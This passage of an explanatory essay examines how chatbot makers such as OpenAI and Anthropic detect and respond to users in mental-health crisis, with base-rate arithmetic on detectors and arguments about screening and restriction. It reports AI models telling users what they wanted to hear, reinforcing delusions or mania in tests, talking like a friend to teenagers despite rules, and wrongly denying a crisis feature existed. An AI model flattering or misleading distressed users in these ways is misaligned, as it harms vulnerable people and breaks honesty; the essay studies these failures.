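To measure these signs, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, asked outside clinicians to review them, and used a detection system to estimate how much real traffic matched the guides. The post gives no error rates for that system, which matter a great deal when the events are so rare. For example, if 0.10% of users showed signs of suicidal planning, and the system caught all of them but also wrongly flagged one in 2,000 of the others, the estimate would be 0.15%, and a third of the flagged users would be false positives. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives and that its estimates may change materially. The true number of people planning suicide could also be higher than estimated, since some never type anything explicit.

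The estimates do not measure harm from ChatGPT, because they do not distinguish users who intended to kill themselves before they opened the app from users whom the chatbot encouraged.

### Defaults for everyone

The evidence best supports warmth as the default. Judging by the UK trial, making a chatbot less warm would probably make users less attached to it, but there is no good reason to expect it to reduce depression.

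Warmth is also hard to separate from agreement. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, tested whether its models could change course partway through old conversations in which an earlier Claude may have told people what they wanted to hear. Haiku 4.5 corrected itself appropriately 37% of the time and Opus 4.5 10%. Anthropic attributed the difference to having trained Haiku to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive, and having toned this down in Opus. A user who is convinced that his friends despise him needs some pushback, but he may stop using a chatbot that argues with him.

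Defaults can also change when a company replaces one model with another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes GPT-5.1 Instant as more conversational than the earlier chat model. In difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, OpenAI's term for unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the version released a month before, though better than the August version. Early measurements in live use also suggested a decline but were too imprecise to confirm it.

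For users under 18, OpenAI's rules forbid ChatGPT from claiming consciousness or suggesting that it has personal feelings for the user. In tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, ChatGPT still talked like a friend when teenagers treated it like a person. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argues that a company able to switch off harmful features for teenagers should do so for adults as well. The argument is strong for features that have no value to adults, but the UK trial can't settle whether claims of feeling have any. The trial's warm chatbots made these claims, but they also joked and took a personal interest in people, so the effect of the claims alone is unknown. A company could still drop the claims for the sake of honesty.

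The idea of reminding people to take a break came from the ChatGPT trial by MIT and OpenAI, according to MIT Media Lab's copy of the Khaleej Times article *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Some people at OpenAI considered the study too small and not rigorous enough, and the company set the suggestion aside for months. ChatGPT had the reminders by October 2025, but OpenAI's announcement includes no results for them. The nearest evidence is the trial in which people gave up AI assistants for two weeks and became slightly less lonely. A reminder that ends a session ten minutes early would presumably do far less, and many people may dismiss it.

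OpenAI also trains ChatGPT to encourage human contact. In one of its examples, a user says they prefer talking to AI, and the model replies that it is there to add to what people give, not to replace them, and asks what makes these conversations easier. The trial with first-semester students is good evidence that contact with other people relieves loneliness, but nobody in it was acting on a chatbot's suggestion. Someone with no friends might find the advice useless or even hurtful. OpenAI could test this advice by asking users a few weeks later whether they had seen anyone.

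Memory, in contrast, was randomized in the UK trial, which detected no effect on mental health. But the memories covered only a month of short conversations, so the result is weak evidence about an assistant that has stored someone's conversations for years.

Several of these defaults are harder to change for a company that sells companionship, because much of what its customers want is affection and a character with feelings. Character.AI's most drastic restriction, the end of open-ended chat for minors, depends on a user's age rather than signs of distress, so it applies even to contented 17-year-olds but doesn't help suicidal adults.

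### Responses to apparent risk

The simplest response to apparent danger is a crisis referral. On Claude.ai, a small model scans conversations, and when it detects possible suicidal thoughts, a banner directs the user to helplines in their country. Anthropic's published protocol also covers people who are worried about someone else and people writing fiction about suicide. Claude is supposed to stay supportive and keep encouraging human contact. Making that contact is left to users, and the protocol describes no alerts to their friends or relatives.

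Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude* tells users that studies consistently find that crisis counselling reduces distress. This supports helplines, but the benefit of a helpline banner also depends on how many people call who would not have called without it. Anthropic's account of its safeguards does not report this number.

Chatbots also fail to make referrals when they should. After OpenAI introduced its teen version of ChatGPT in August 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute found that the chatbot missed more than one in four warranted crisis referrals across the mental health conditions tested. Common Sense Media (2026) had found Claude's crisis features strong in tests that also used accounts posing as teenagers. The assessments took place months apart, so they can't be used to rank the two products fairly.

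Another response is to change what the chatbot writes. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending conversations with signs of acute distress to slower reasoning models, which it believed applied safety rules more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). A month later, OpenAI retrained the default model. The table shows the results in conversations that OpenAI chose for their difficulty.

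| Topic | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Acceptable replies in automated tests, August and October versions of GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% and 97% |

The automated scores are less trustworthy than the clinicians' judgements because OpenAI used the same guides to teach the model and to grade it. But the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable.

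In August 2026, the independent evaluator Transluce published a test of 77 versions of AI models from several companies, using more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 157 invented users in crisis. GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the relevant conversations, compared with 2% to 36% for the newest models. Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. Apart from showing helpline banners, the consumer apps were generally no safer than the same models used outside the apps. Most of the improvement therefore seems to be in the models' own behaviour, which applies to every user.

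A danger may become visible only across several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. The notes improved safe responses by 39% in tests about suicide and self-harm that spanned several conversations. People showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes, so other users seem to lose little.

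All of these results concern the quality of replies. A suicidal person probably does better if a chatbot doesn't help them plan suicide. It is less clear how much a more carefully worded sympathetic reply improves anyone's life, and only a follow-up of real users could measure that.

ChatGPT can also alert another person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature for adults. The user names someone in the settings, and that person has a week to accept. If ChatGPT later detects a serious risk of self-harm, it tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff aim to review the case within an hour and then decide whether to notify the contact. The notification gives the general reason for concern but includes nothing the user wrote.

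OpenAI told NPR that adoption of ChatGPT's crisis feature was good but gave no numbers (*ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis*, 2026). ChatGPT had never told the reporter, her editor or several other users about the feature, and when a colleague asked about it by voice, the chatbot at first suggested that she was thinking of another app. Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, told NPR that people in her focus groups had wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. This is evidence that people who know the problem well want such a feature, but it does not show that the feature reduces suicide attempts.

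Someone with no close friend or relative has nobody to name, so the feature is least available to the users who are most likely to confide only in a chatbot.

The most drastic response is to restrict what a person at risk can do. A narrow restriction, such as refusing to give instructions for self-harm, is easy to defend, but cutting off a companion or ending all emotional conversation is harder to defend. None of the trials described so far tested these broader restrictions in distressed users, and the Reddit posts about companions that were withdrawn suggest that a sudden loss can itself cause distress.

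### What a detector gets right and wrong

Every measure that activates only when a user seems at risk depends on a detector. Suppose a chatbot has a million weekly users, 0.15% of whom are planning suicide. Suppose also that its detector has 80% sensitivity (it flags 80% of these users) and 99% specificity (it correctly ignores 99% of the others).

A second hypothetical detector screens for depression, which affects 26.5% of the same users. This is roughly the share of American adults who scored above the PHQ-9 threshold in the survey by Perlis and colleagues. Depression is harder to recognize in ordinary messages, so the detector's assumed sensitivity and specificity are both 80%.

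| | Suicidal planning | Depression |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | 1,500 | 265,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 1,200 | 212,000 |
| Missed | 300 | 53,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 9,985 | 147,000 |
| Share of all users flagged | 1.1% | 36% |
| Share of flags that are right | 11% | 59% |

The last row comes from the formula

share of flags that are right = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·(1 − c))

where p is the share of users affected, s is the sensitivity and c is the specificity. The suicide detector makes far fewer errors per person, but about nine in ten of its flags are wrong because almost everyone it examines is safe. For half of its flags to be right, its specificity would have to rise to 99.88%.

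The suicide detector's errors also accumulate. If they fell at random each week, it would wrongly flag 41% of safe users at least once in a year. In practice, it would probably flag the same people repeatedly, such as crime novelists, so the errors would affect fewer users.

Whether it is good enough for 11% of the suicide detector's flags to be correct depends on the response. The detector raises 8.3 false alarms for each correct flag, so a response does more good than harm if it helps a person in danger more than 8.3 times as much as it harms someone flagged by mistake. A helpline banner easily passes this test, since it takes up a few seconds of a novelist's time and might save a life. It is therefore reasonable for Anthropic to show its banner to people who are writing fiction. Messaging a flagged person's mother might not pass, and sending police to the person's home is even harder to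 justify.

Human review makes a stronger response possible. If reviewers confirmed 90% of the correct flags and rejected 95% of the false alarms, they would send 1,080 alerts about people in danger and roughly 500 about people who are safe, so 68% of alerts would be right. However, 420 of the 1,500 people planning suicide would go without an alert, compared with 300 without review.

Review also takes many people. Among a billion users, the hypothetical detector would produce about 11 million flags a week, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 23,000 full-time reviewers. If only 1% of users had named a trusted contact, about 230 reviewers could handle those users' flags. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read.

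A company can spare many families a false alarm by waiting for repeated warning signs, but it will then miss a teenager who opens up only once. ChatGPT's alerts to parents may work like this. Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating from more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, but received no alerts. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

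### Acute danger and ordinary depression

Depression calls for a different response because a detector would flag so many people. In the example, a company that restricted everyone flagged would restrict 359,000 users, including 147,000 who were not depressed, and would still miss 53,000 who were. If a gentler or more careful reply helps more than a third of users and does not harm the rest, it is simpler to make it the default.

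Suicide risk and depression also differ in urgency. Someone planning suicide may act within hours, so a company has reason to interrupt them before it is sure they are at risk. Depression usually lasts for weeks or months, and treatment takes time to work, so little is lost by letting people decide for themselves when to seek it. A chatbot could tell anyone who describes a long spell of low mood that effective treatments exist, and offer to help them find one. This requires no diagnosis, and a user who is just tired can ignore it.

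Chatbots are better at recognizing explicit danger than danger that is implied or becomes clear only over time. Anthropic found that its Claude 4.5 models responded appropriately to about 99% of single messages that clearly signalled risk. In longer conversations, where the user's situation emerged gradually, the figure was 86% for Opus 4.5 and 78% for Sonnet 4.5. Transluce found that new models still sometimes agreed to creative writing requests when details suggested that the writing was about the user's own suicide. Common Sense Media praises Claude's handling of emergencies but concludes that it often misjudges whether to inform, listen or refer someone elsewhere, and advises teenagers not to use it for emotional support. A system that sorted users into "depressed" and "not depressed" would depend on recognizing less explicit signs, which chatbots do less reliably.

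### The dispute over screening

The case for screening is that users may tell a chatbot things they tell nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend, and who later died by suicide. A doctor can't respond to a warning sign that appears only in a chat window. Screening could also reach people before they are desperate enough to call a helpline.

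Detection reduces every user's privacy, because a detector has to read all users' messages to find the 0.15%. Automated scanning troubles people less than what may follow it. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations and Reporting Content To Police* reposted a critical report in 2025 after OpenAI disclosed that staff review conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others. That policy concerned threats to other people, but a suicidal user who reads such a headline may think it also applies to them.

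A flag is also a guess about someone's mental health, and a wrong guess can persist. Graders gave OpenAI's safety summaries an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors. If a summary wrongly records a novelist's plot as her own intention, ChatGPT may treat her next innocent question as a warning sign. OpenAI limits this risk by deleting the summaries after a time and using them only for serious concerns. A lasting label of "depressed" would be more dangerous, especially if an insurer or employer obtained it.

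Screening can take useful support away from the people it correctly identifies. A woman who wants to describe a terrible week may get a helpline number each time she mentions feeling hopeless, until she stops mentioning it. Anthropic tests whether Claude offers resources without being overbearing. The company's models refuse fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests about suicide, such as questions about prevention research.

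People may hide their distress if they know a company is watching for it. In the invented example, suppose a fifth of the 1,500 people planning suicide stop writing about it because they fear an alert. The detector would then catch 960 of them instead of 1,200, and the 300 who went silent would also lose the careful replies and the helpline number. No one knows how many people react this way. Alerts to family or police presumably carry a greater risk of silencing people than a banner that only the user sees.

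OpenAI's trusted contacts feature is opt-in, which answers much of the objection about consent but means it reaches fewer people. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR that people who seriously consider suicide often believe they are a burden on others. Such people may be the least likely to nominate a contact. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University would offer the feature to all users before any emergency. That seems clearly better than waiting for a crisis, because it singles nobody out and doesn't require detecting who is at risk before asking.

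### Why higher risk does not justify restriction

Limiting depressed users' access to a chatbot helps them only if the chatbot was making them worse. They are more likely than other users to be in a bad state a month later, but that alone doesn't justify the restriction. In the regression equation for moderation, c is the extra distress that depressed people would have without a chatbot, and b + d is the chatbot's effect on them. Taking the chatbot away removes b + d but leaves c unchanged, however large it is.

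Suppose that over six months 20% of depressed people get worse without a chatbot and 17% with one, while the figures for everyone else are 5% and 4%. Depressed users are then more than four times as likely as other users to get worse, so the company would be correct to identify them as a high-risk group. But if it cut off everyone flagged by the hypothetical depression detector, about 6,400 more depressed people and 1,500 more people without depression would get worse.

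Even good evidence that depression is a moderator would not be enough to justify restricting a chatbot for depressed users. If the chatbot lowers most people's distress by 0.2 points and depressed people's by 0.1 points, depression is a moderator, but depressed people would still be worse off without the chatbot. Restriction makes sense if the chatbot harms them compared with what they would do instead, and if the restriction does not cause more harm than it prevents.

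A company could test directly whether its response to at-risk users helps them by randomizing that response. It would be wrong to withhold help from people planning suicide, but the company could compare two versions of a helpline banner and count how many people call. For depression, it could invite flagged users into a trial and randomly give half of them shorter sessions or a less affectionate chatbot. A trial of about 10,500 people could reliably detect a fall from 17% to 15% in the share who get worse. OpenAI already compares versions of its models on live users, so it would mainly need to add users' consent and a questionnaire some months later.
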